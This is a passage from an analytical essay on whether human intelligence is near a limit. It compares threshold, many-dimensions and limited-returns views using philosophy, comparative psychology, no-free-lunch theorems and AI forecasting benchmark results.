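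The clerk's job is so simple that one can imagine training a very patient chimpanzee to do it. Given an extremely long time, the chimpanzee could simulate a physicist's brain working on quantum theory. Perhaps there would be some understanding in the system of animal, rules and paper, but the chimpanzee itself would understand only the rules. A human who simulated an alien mind with a very large notebook would be in the same position.

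Real proofs raise much the same problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof required a computer to check nearly two thousand arrangements of regions, far more work than anyone could do by hand, and many mathematicians complained that it gave them no sense of *why* four colours are enough. Understanding a proof in the usual sense means knowing which steps contain the main idea, being able to put it in other words, and seeing where else it might work. This seems to require keeping many parts of the proof in mind at once, and a notebook doesn't increase the number a person can keep in mind.

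Defenders of the threshold view can reasonably reply that people get around their small working memory by packing many ideas into one. A child has to think about each step of a long multiplication, while an engineer treats a whole area of calculus as a single tool. The combined idea can then become part of a larger one, and nobody has found a point at which this process must stop. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was, which fits this account. Einstein could leave the details on paper and take the important points back into his head to reason further with them.

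This is a much better argument than the one from Turing, but it is also less certain. It works for subjects that someone can break into pieces small enough for a human mind. Physics has been such a subject so far. But there might be a subject whose shortest useful explanation has ten thousand parts that make sense only together, and Turing's theorem gives no reason to think otherwise. Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers assumes that there is no such subject, or that we could always redesign ourselves to understand it.

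### Truths closed to human minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks we have already run into a limit on what humans can understand. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if it can never form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be free of such limits.

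McGinn's example is how the brain produces consciousness. When we look inward we find our experiences but not our brains, and when we study a brain, by eye or with a scanner, we find matter arranged in space but no experiences. He argued that the theories we invent to explain what we see in the brain will only ever introduce more things of the same physical kind. He concluded that some property of the brain links it to consciousness, and that we cannot form a concept of that property. He insisted that the property is not magical and might not puzzle a different sort of mind at all.

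If this is coherent, Deutsch is wrong to say that a permanent limit on human understanding would bring back the supernatural. McGinn may still be wrong about consciousness, since people can form concepts far from anything they perceive. Mathematicians work with spaces of sixteen dimensions, though nobody can picture one, and quantum theory describes things unlike anything in experience. Few people in 1700 could have imagined what sort of thing would explain heredity, and we can't tell from a long failure to explain consciousness whether the answer is impossible for us to understand or just difficult.

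We also can't settle the question by looking for gaps in our own understanding. In *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, Sullivan reports LeCun's remark that we seem general to ourselves because we can only consider problems we can think of. This weakens any argument from the success of science, since a mind with large blind spots might also be pleased with its progress. But it isn't evidence that we have such blind spots.

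### A low threshold

Some AI researchers hold a more modest version of the threshold view, in which general intelligence is nearly all or nothing. In their view, a mind crosses the threshold when it can build a mental model of any new situation, including an abstract one, and make plans using whatever model it has built. They don't claim that humans can understand everything.

Suppose you forgot noughts and crosses and someone explained the rules again. After an hour alone, you could easily beat an opponent who moved at random, even without practising, because you could see from the rules that the centre square is valuable. On the threshold view, an animal that meets a new fruit has to taste it, and learns what the fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time. It can't plan with an idea that hasn't come with a reward or punishment. If so, there may be no halfway point between a mind that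 can plan with any new concept and one that can't.

Critics reply that crossing such a threshold does not make skills easy to acquire. Very simple devices can be universal computers, but this doesn't make it easier to find a program that translates French. Ordinary computers crossed Turing's threshold decades ago, and programmers soon combined them with general methods of planning, but no sudden leap in ability followed. Most of the later gains came from better algorithms, more data and larger machines. The critics think human history went the same way, with language letting people accumulate useful ideas over thousands of generations. They also suspect that other animals have much the same basic ability to learn and plan, and mainly lack the accumulated ideas to use it on. An ape can't be told the rules of a game, so we can't test whether it could reason from them.

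Both sides could be partly right. A mind may need some minimum ability before it can learn from books, and nearly everything it achieves may still depend on what it learns from them.

### Above the threshold

Egan's two computers show how much can change without any new threshold. The iMac had a processor with more than 300 times the clock speed of the Amiga's, and about 2,000 times as much memory. Egan also made an exception for responding to events in real time. This is a large exception for a mind, because conversations, surgery, business and war all require an answer before the situation changes. A person who could match every thought of a superintelligence, but needed a century for each, would not be its equal in any of them.

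A universal machine can perform better without more speed or memory if it uses a better method. A reader of *Interview with Greg Egan* pointed out that the chess program Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger than Chessmaster on the same hardware. Rybka's better way of choosing moves gave it an expected score of about ten points in every eleven games against Chessmaster.

Deutsch allows for this. He told Harris that better programs could also differ from us in the quality of their knowledge, and that IQ itself is "just knowledge of a certain type". If knowledge includes knowing how to find a promising idea or notice a mistake, then he would describe most of what proponents of the gradient view call greater intelligence as greater knowledge. He would add that people could learn these methods too. Perhaps they could, but a mind that already had them would be well ahead of us while we learned,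 and would presumably be learning too.

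## The many-dimensions view: there is no single scale

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belongs on a single scale of intelligence, but neither objected to using one. Defenders of the many-dimensions view do object, because they think any such scale is arbitrary. Biologists argued about whether animals could be ranked this way long before anyone had the same argument about machines.

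### The ladder of species

Aristotle arranged nature on a scale that ran from rocks through plants and animals up to humans, and later writers put angels and God above us. Darwin's theory replaced the scale with a branching tree, but some psychologists were still using the scale a century later. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two kinds of learning problem. In one, an animal learns which of two options brings food, then the experimenter repeatedly switches the rewarded option and records whether the animal adjusts faster each time. Bitterman reported that rats did and goldfish didn't, though he later retracted the goldfish claim. He labelled each performance "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones, and he took this to show how new abilities appear as we "ascend the phyletic scale".

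William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this way of thinking in 1969. As Macphail (1987) recounts in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, they pointed out that living species are the tips of the evolutionary tree's branches. Rats and goldfish, for example, share an ancestor that was neither, and both lines have been evolving ever since. So living species don't form a single scale, and comparing them in order from fish to monkey doesn't show the steps by which intelligence evolved.

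Macphail agrees with this, but the argument is about ancestry, not ability. Giraffes and mice are also on separate evolutionary branches, and giraffes are still taller. He says it is reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it can solve a wider range of problems, even if the two evolved along quite different paths. In his reading, experiments had not shown any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, and humans owed their superiority to language. If he is right, a ranking of vertebrates by intelligence would have only two levels, with humans above all the others.

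Rejecting a ranking of minds requires the further claim that their abilities don't rise and fall together. The psychologist Robert Lockard made this claim in 1971, when he wrote that what his colleagues called intelligence was "an aggregate of special abilities", each evolved to meet some problem in an animal's surroundings. *Heliconius* butterflies are a good example. They feed on pollen from widely spaced plants and have to remember the route, and the part of their brain that stores such memories has greatly expanded. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) describes experiments in which these butterflies have better long-term visual memory than their relatives but are no better at learning about smells. Leadbeater and Thornton prefer to treat each lineage as its own endpoint rather than rank them all. They add that even Darwin, who did so much to discredit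 the idea of a ladder of species, discussed animal minds mainly by how similar they were to ours.

Some psychologists have defended a kind of ladder. Greenberg (1995), in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, argued for sorting animals into grades without regard to ancestry, for example by how flexibly they behave. He proposed three grades of primate: those without language, apes that had learned to use some, and humans. But he also granted that classification is always somewhat subjective and that many orderly arrangements are possible, which is close to the critics' own objection. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, call the idea of a general capacity the dominant paradigm in their field, although they think it is mistaken. Biologists have rejected the ladder of descent, but they still disagree about whether animals' abilities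 rise and fall together.

### Gardner's intelligences and Kelly's machines

The psychologist Howard Gardner made a similar case about people in *Frames of Mind* (1983). He listed seven intelligences, including language, music, control of the body and understanding other people. He rejected the older view of the mind as an all-purpose device for handling information, and argued that people are ready for some intellectual operations and badly prepared for others. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as arithmetic, tend to do well on others, such as reading, which counts against the idea that the seven are independent. But this correlation may not hold outside our species. A pocket calculator, for example, does arithmetic faster than people do but can't read.

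Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, applied the argument to AI in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website The Technium, he asks how anyone would rank an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale by intelligence. Nobody has a measurement for this. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is better than humans can do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and he expects AI to produce hundreds of unfamiliar kinds of thinking instead of more of our kind.

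He also predicts that no single system will outdo us at everything we do, because engineers can't optimize every dimension of a design at once. A Swiss Army knife, for example, does many jobs only tolerably. After two hundred years of industry, various machines can outdo people at running, lifting and precision cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

The rule about trade-offs is sound for designs with the same budget and technology, but much weaker otherwise. A modern phone is a compromise between a camera, a calculator, a map and a music player, yet it takes better pictures than most digital cameras from 2000. Trade-offs are a reason to expect a general-purpose machine to do worse than a specialized machine built with equal resources, but little reason to expect it to do worse than a human brain, which is itself full of compromises.

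Kelly also asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. On his own view, the question only makes sense for one ability at a time, and humans are not at the maximum in arithmetic or memory, since he says machines exceed us at both. He admits at the end that he could be wrong and that someone might discover a universal measure.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize the familiar story in which AI progresses from narrow skill to human level and then to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who compares chatbots to savants, people who combine a disability with an extraordinary talent. Such a system never goes through a stage of resembling an ordinary person. Its makers would have to make it worse at some things to create that resemblance.

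They make three objections to "human level" as a standard. One is that the standard shifts. Many people considered chess a summit of the human intellect until computers mastered it, and then decided that chess didn't show much after all. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, supposedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI anymore. This objection is the weakest of the three, because people who change their minds may have learned something. Many had assumed that anything able to play chess brilliantly could do many other things too, and Deep Blue showed that they were wrong.

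Their second charge, that the standard is vague, is more serious. To measure overall intelligence properly, someone would have to divide all thinking into kinds of task, decide how much each kind matters, test the system on all of them and combine the results. The combining rule might need to penalize very low scores on important kinds of task, so that very high scores on others could not mask them. Reasonable people would make each of these choices differently and get very different totals.

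They also argue that human level, even if it could be defined precisely, would be an arbitrary standard for measuring other minds. People read slowly, can keep very little in mind at once, struggle with abstract logic and soon lose skills they don't practise. Their plans would fail almost immediately in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or in interstellar space, and they would do badly against dolphins on a test of echolocation.

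In place of this standard, Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish *familiar intelligence*, which resembles ours, from *strange intelligence*, which doesn't. Familiarity comes in degrees. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has a body and has to find food and a mate. An AI system shares none of that background. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same subject.

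Their main example is a flaw in programs that label images. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference, and the program will label it as something else entirely. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see, although some critics had concluded from such errors that the programs understood nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions. Something immune to our illusions might find our mistakes ridiculous, but it would be wrong to infer that we lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has general intelligence, because the test was designed to correlate with other abilities only in humans.

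This is good advice about how to read test results, but it sets no limit on how capable a strange mind could become. For that, Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on a forecast that we will probably keep some strengths AI systems can't match, as long as their architecture differs from ours. A different design is a good reason to expect a different pattern of strengths, but a weaker reason to expect that machines will stay worse than us at something. Cars work on different principles from horses, and horses are still better on rocky hillsides. Electronic calculators also work on different principles from abacuses, but the abacus no longer has any advantage at arithmetic.

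### Specialists who cannot see their gaps

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include Yann LeCun, think people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many things, such as planning a journey, recognizing objects and reasoning about abstractions, and humanity as a whole can train somebody for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because we define generality by a list of things humans can do and then call ourselves general for doing everything on the list.

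They see evidence of specialization in Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which is easy for us, was much harder to program than chess, which is hard for us. This is probably because our ancestors' survival depended on moving about, not on chess. So how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it is. They suggest that our intelligence feels general to us because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

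Goldfeder and colleagues think "artificial general intelligence" is a confused goal, so they propose another, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system would qualify if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure its progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. They expect the best results from specialists such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and they think a different AI should do tasks like folding laundry.

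Measuring speed of learning still leaves the problem of weights. If one system learns a language in a day and a trade in a year, and another does the reverse, somebody has to decide which matters more. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to define usefulness, which they need to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks.

### No free lunch

Part of their case against generality comes from a theorem. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on one class of problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest.

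A small example shows why. Each of three drawers in a row may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Ann and Ben may each open two drawers and want to find at least one coin. Ann opens the left and middle drawers, and Ben opens the left and right. Each succeeds in six of the eight arrangements. In the four arrangements where exactly one of the left and middle drawers has a coin, Ann succeeds four times and Ben three. In the other four, where those drawers are both full or both empty, Ann succeeds twice and Ben three times. A cleverer searcher, who chose the second drawer after seeing inside the first, would also succeed in six, because when all eight arrangements are equally likely, the contents of one drawer give no clue to the contents of another.

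The same is true of learning from examples. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version in which every learner, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples, is wrong exactly as often as random guessing. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a scientist who always chooses the method that has done best in tests so far with one who always chooses the method that has done worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well.

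If average performance over all possible problems were the right measure of intelligence, people would be no more intelligent than worms, and neither would do better than chance. So anyone who thinks humans are more intelligent than worms is giving some problems more weight than others. The theorem can't show that humans in particular are specialists, because it implies that every mind has the same average.

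The average also describes a very unusual world. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition a set of equally likely problems must satisfy for the no-free-lunch result to hold. For a map of the heights in a landscape, this means that if we cut the map into tiny squares and shuffle them, every possible arrangement must be as likely as the original. Real landscapes don't satisfy this condition, because the ground a metre away from a hilltop is usually high too. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either.

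Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, describe the difference in terms of *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that can produce a piece of data. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list, and the chance of shortening such a list by 21 or more digits is less than one in a million. Nearly all possible data sets are like the coin tosses, but real ones usually compress well.

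They then tested whether one learner could exploit this in several unrelated areas. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, into pictures and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The pictures didn't look like objects, but the networks still learned to make useful predictions. Goldblum and colleagues attribute this to a general preference for simple patterns, which they also found in language models, even before training.

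Wolpert describes the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a tool for comparing methods, not a claim about the world. He also has an answer for critics who merely point out that the real world is different. Knowing that the drawers follow *some* pattern doesn't help Ann or Ben, because Ann's method is better if the left and middle drawers always differ, and Ben's is better if they always match. A preference for simplicity is one more assumption about the world, as Wolpert would say. But if that assumption works for pictures, airline delays and text, a single learner can be good at all of them, and that is enough for it to count as a general learner.

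Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument for specialists is that a system with limited energy has less of it for each task as it takes on more tasks. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common. When tasks overlap, practice at one can improve performance at another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that training on several tasks can also make a system worse at each. How much a general system loses therefore depends on the tasks, and the theorem doesn't determine it.

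### Ranking minds without a scale

Suppose three systems take tests in mathematics and negotiation, each marked out of 100. The last two columns give their overall marks when one subject counts for 70 percent and the other for 30.

| System | Mathematics | Negotiation | Mathematics counts 70% | Negotiation counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 72 | 48 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 63 | 67 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 89 | 81 |

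A is ahead of B if mathematics counts for more than four-sevenths of the total, and B is ahead if it counts for less. Nothing about the two systems determines the right weight, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this pair. But C beats both of them under any weights, because it is better at each subject. C would still come first if an examiner stretched or squeezed either set of marks but kept their order, so the marks only need to rank the systems correctly in each subject.

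Dominance of this kind is the best reply to the many-dimensions view. A mind better than humans at everything that matters would be above us even if there were no scale of intelligence. Macphail's remark about the species that solves a wider range of problems is an early form of this idea.

The reply removes the weights, but somebody still has to choose the tasks. If we divided mathematics into a thousand narrow skills, C would probably be worse than A at a few of them and would no longer dominate. On a long enough list, hardly any mind dominates another. Humans don't dominate squirrels, for example, because squirrels are better at finding buried acorns. So "everything that matters" requires a judgement about what matters, and people will make it from a human point of view. That bias would make a machine's win more convincing, because a list of things humans care about will contain many things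 humans are good at. If a machine beat us at all of them, adding skills we lack, such as echolocation, would not put us back ahead.

A mind can also fall just short of dominance. Suppose C scores only 20 in a third subject, while A and B score 50. If mathematics and negotiation count equally, C stays ahead of both until the third subject makes up 40 percent of the total weight. Few subjects deserve that much weight, except when a weakness in one spoils everything else, as when a brilliant surgeon sometimes operates on the wrong patient. A simple average would hide such a weakness, so the penalty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention might be needed. The strange failures they predict in AI systems would do most to keep those systems below us if they were of this kind.

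Many weaknesses are not decisive. People have enormous power over squirrels even though squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are, and a person who needed to find several thousand acorns could write down their locations. A machine might likewise be worse than us at several things and still be far more capable in most situations where we competed with it.

Kelly's point about machines as a class suggests another route to dominance. A dispatcher could send every mathematics question to A and every negotiation to B. The pair would then score 90 and 70, at least matching either system alone on both subjects. If for each thing we do there were some machine that could beat us at it, a large enough collection with a good dispatcher would beat us at all of them. But the dispatcher would have to recognize what kind of problem it was facing, and many jobs don't divide neatly. Agreeing on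 a price for a new bridge, for example, takes mathematics and negotiation together.

If a collection of parts can count as one mind in humans, it is hard to see why a well-coordinated collection of programs could not. Kelly might object that such a collection is not one entity, but he describes the human mind as a society of smaller minds, a phrase he takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Goldfeder and colleagues, who call the brain "a system of systems", recommend building AI in the same way, by combining specialists where a job needs several.

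Their own goal comes close to requiring dominance. A system with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence could learn to beat us at any human task, though not necessarily at all of them at once, since it might need time to learn each task and might lose one skill while acquiring another. LeCun can therefore tell Hassabis that general intelligence doesn't exist and still expect machines to surpass people at whatever people can do.

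## The limited-returns view: more intelligence soon stops paying

On the limited-returns view, a machine could surpass people at every mental task and still achieve little more than they do, because much of the world resembles games in which extra intelligence doesn't help. A careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as anyone, and a genius has no advantage at roulette. Humans may therefore be near the limit of what intelligence can achieve, even if far more intelligent minds are possible.

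The view therefore allows for superhuman machines. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted that machines would pass the human level in 30 or 40 years, but doubted that their intelligence would then run away. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly argues that today's sceptics don't dispute the direction of progress. Their best arguments suggest only that machines will improve more slowly and change less than enthusiasts expect.

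Walsh lists physical limits such as the speed of light, and suggests that anything as complex as intelligence may have limits of its own. He sees no reason to think that humans are either close to those limits or far below them. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits might be so far away that no machine would reach them in practice. Neither knows where the limits are, so to get any further we have to look at what stops a mind in particular cases.

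### The mind and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the neural-network toolkit Keras, went further than Walsh in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He described the brain as one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and human culture. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken a language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet concluded that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit what we can do. He thought that if brains were the limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power, and in practice they don't.

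Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, and this didn't stop humans from becoming far more capable than chimpanzees. He also argued that the modest power of geniuses proves little, because no genius has had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. His best example is the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself, without the stronger players and huge stock of recorded games that humans learn from.

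So a machine can sometimes do without human culture. But Go makes this unusually easy, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and learn immediately who won each one. Chollet's argument is strongest where the only way to learn something is to try it in the world and wait, as when testing what a new drug does to the liver.

Yudkowsky also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but whose computers don't speed up to match. He guesses that their progress might be 50 times faster. If he is right, brains are a bottleneck in AI research, but other bottlenecks would cancel out 95 percent of the extra speed.

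### Intelligence and power

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades. In their view, the important quality is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans owe most of theirs to technology. A person today can do far more than someone with much the same brain could do 10,000 years ago. So they think AI systems should be compared with people who use AI, not with people working without it.

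Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* trace the steps from a new method to a product, to its first users, and to a society that has adapted to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in which he and Kapoor restate their thesis, describes a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society. A more intelligent system speeds up only some of the steps in this chain.

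*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted online in 2026, objects that people developed all this technology by being intelligent. It adds that treating a person and an AI system as one unit credits the person with every improvement in the system. Human-computer chess teams used to beat computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the human no longer helped.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where they think slowness holds people back. But they think few tasks are like chess. In many others, they say, events are partly random, which produces an "irreducible error", and "human performance is essentially near that limit". The online reply cites protein folding, where human efforts had stalled at about 40 percent accuracy before AlphaFold reached about 90. People could easily have mistaken the earlier plateau for a natural limit.

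### Four obstacles that reasoning may not remove

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Weather is the standard example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would then let us forecast two days further ahead, and forecasting two weeks further ahead would take measurements 128 times as accurate. A more intelligent forecaster would make better use of the existing measurements, but would still need better instruments to get more accurate ones.

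Some problems are hard even for a mind that knows all the relevant facts. Suppose someone wants to split 50 objects into two groups of equal weight by trying every possible split. There are about 560 trillion splits, and each extra object doubles the number. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more objects in the same time. Walsh argues that this kind of *computational hardness* will keep many problems out of reach even if computers improve exponentially, and that for some of them even good approximate answers are too hard to find.

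Walsh grants that much of this theory concerns the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is famously hard, yet in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points. The number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits, so they used better methods than checking every one. Walsh also mentions problems that no computer can solve at all. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve those, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

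Waiting for *experiments* is a different kind of obstacle. If doctors want to know whether a cancer treatment helps patients live five years longer, they have to wait five years. Suppose one candidate drug in ten works and researchers test them one after another. They will need 50 years on average to find a good one. If better reasoning raised the success rate to one in two, they would need only ten years. No amount of intelligence would get the average below five years unless someone found an earlier sign, such as a change in patients' blood, that reliably showed whether the drug was working.

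Finally, *noise* can limit how much intelligence improves prediction. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet describes a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time. A simple rule can learn this from a couple of hundred tosses. After that, anyone who sees only the results can do no better than call heads every time and be right 73 percent of the time, however intelligent they are. Someone who could film the coin leaving the thumb and calculate its spin might do much better. Physicists think that no extra information would help predict when a single radioactive atom will decay. Nobody knows how much of the apparent noise in elections and wars more information would remove.

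### Marginal returns

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a useful way to think about all of these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking the same about intelligence. Its *marginal returns* are how much a given job would benefit from more of it, and estimating them means asking what would limit the job if intelligence were plentiful.

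Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, uses this question to challenge Amodei's own optimism. His main example is the Manhattan Project, which gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost, while about 80 percent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

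Costs alone don't show what held the project back, because the plants would have been useless without a design. But the history supports Mukunda in the case of the uranium bomb. The physicists had finished designing it months before there was enough uranium to put in it, so cleverer physicists would not have had it ready any sooner. The simple design didn't work with plutonium, however, and the physicists had to invent a much more difficult one for the plutonium bomb. So the returns to intelligence can be close to zero for one part of a project and very high for another.

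Mukunda also thinks the returns will fall over time. People apply intelligence first where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, so it helps less with the problems that remain. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers now as in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. But chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers, and AI could in effect add many more.

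Even allowing for the bottlenecks, Amodei thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold speed-up would be "limited" only by comparison with an intelligence explosion. He argues that obstacles that can't be overcome in the short run may be overcome later. An intelligent enough system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or design the instrument that collects the missing data. He and Mukunda disagree largely about how often this will work.

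Walsh means the kind of diminishing returns that also worried Chalmers, in which each generation of machines gains less than the last and the total may never pass a fixed level. Yampolskiy answers that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... He is right, but this series grows slowly. The total passes 10 only after 12,367 terms, and 20 only after about 272 million. Machines that improved this way would have no ceiling, but their makers could hardly tell them from machines that had one.

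### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that nobody could forecast the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead. The smallest disturbances in the air grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If he was right, chaos prevents any intelligence with realistic instruments from forecasting those details much further ahead.

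In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested this with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind had trained on decades of past weather. They took forecasts for 2020 and adjusted the starting conditions slightly until the model's output matched what had happened. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days.

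Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim found the adjustments by looking at the later weather. Their results show that very good starting conditions might make much longer forecasts possible, but there are reasons to doubt even this. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so many of the adjustments were probably making up for GraphCast's own flaws. Tobias Selz and George Craig also found in 2023 that tiny disturbances grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. A model with that fault would make the weather look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit is therefore less certain than it was, but nobody has exceeded it in a real forecast.

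### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. In forecasting, AI is usually compared with *superforecasters*, people with a long record of accurate predictions.

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. It projected that models would match the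 superforecasters in late 2026.

They did so slightly early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the results for July 2026. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, performed statistically indistinguishably from the superforecasters, as did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

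The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so they and the new systems answered different questions, and the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the systems are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually win by chance. Good Judgment has a stake because it sells human forecasts, but both objections are reasonable.

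A tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem, because people and machines answer the same questions in the same weeks. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap is like the professionals giving 60 percent to what actually happened and the bots giving 49, while a 0.26-point gap is like 60 percent against 59.8. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

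Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up so far, but only barely, because machines have caught up with trained humans without clearly passing them. If people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, the machines should now level off; otherwise they should pull ahead within a year or two.

Forecasting results offer some evidence for a limit. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) looked at ForecastBench's market questions, where forecasters can see the current market price. By 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than they would have by copying the price, and none had clearly done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Perhaps the price already contains nearly everything anyone could know. But it may also take many more questions to detect a small advantage over the market.

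In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander considers how much forecasting can still improve. He starts with a 2010 study, co-written by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on film revenues. Alexander replies that sports leagues use salary caps and similar rules to keep matches unpredictable, because nobody would watch otherwise. Skilled forecasters improve on guessing about three times as much in geopolitics as in sport.

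Alexander then estimates how well the best possible AI could forecast, assuming it would improve on today's forecasters about as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. If a market gives a 50 percent chance to something that will in fact happen, he estimates that the best possible AI would, on average, give it between 54 and 62 percent. He admits that these calculations are rough, and they depend entirely on which earlier advances are chosen. But they suggest that the truth could lie between the two sides, with AI able to forecast meaningfully better than humans but still far from perfectly.

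People clearly aren't at the limit when forecasting AI itself. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single surprise might be bad luck, but random noise would produce errors in both directions, so a long run of errors in the same direction is a sign that forecasters are missing something they could learn.

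### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They pointed out that in most tests of AI persuasion, subjects who are persuaded lose nothing, or at most a small bonus.

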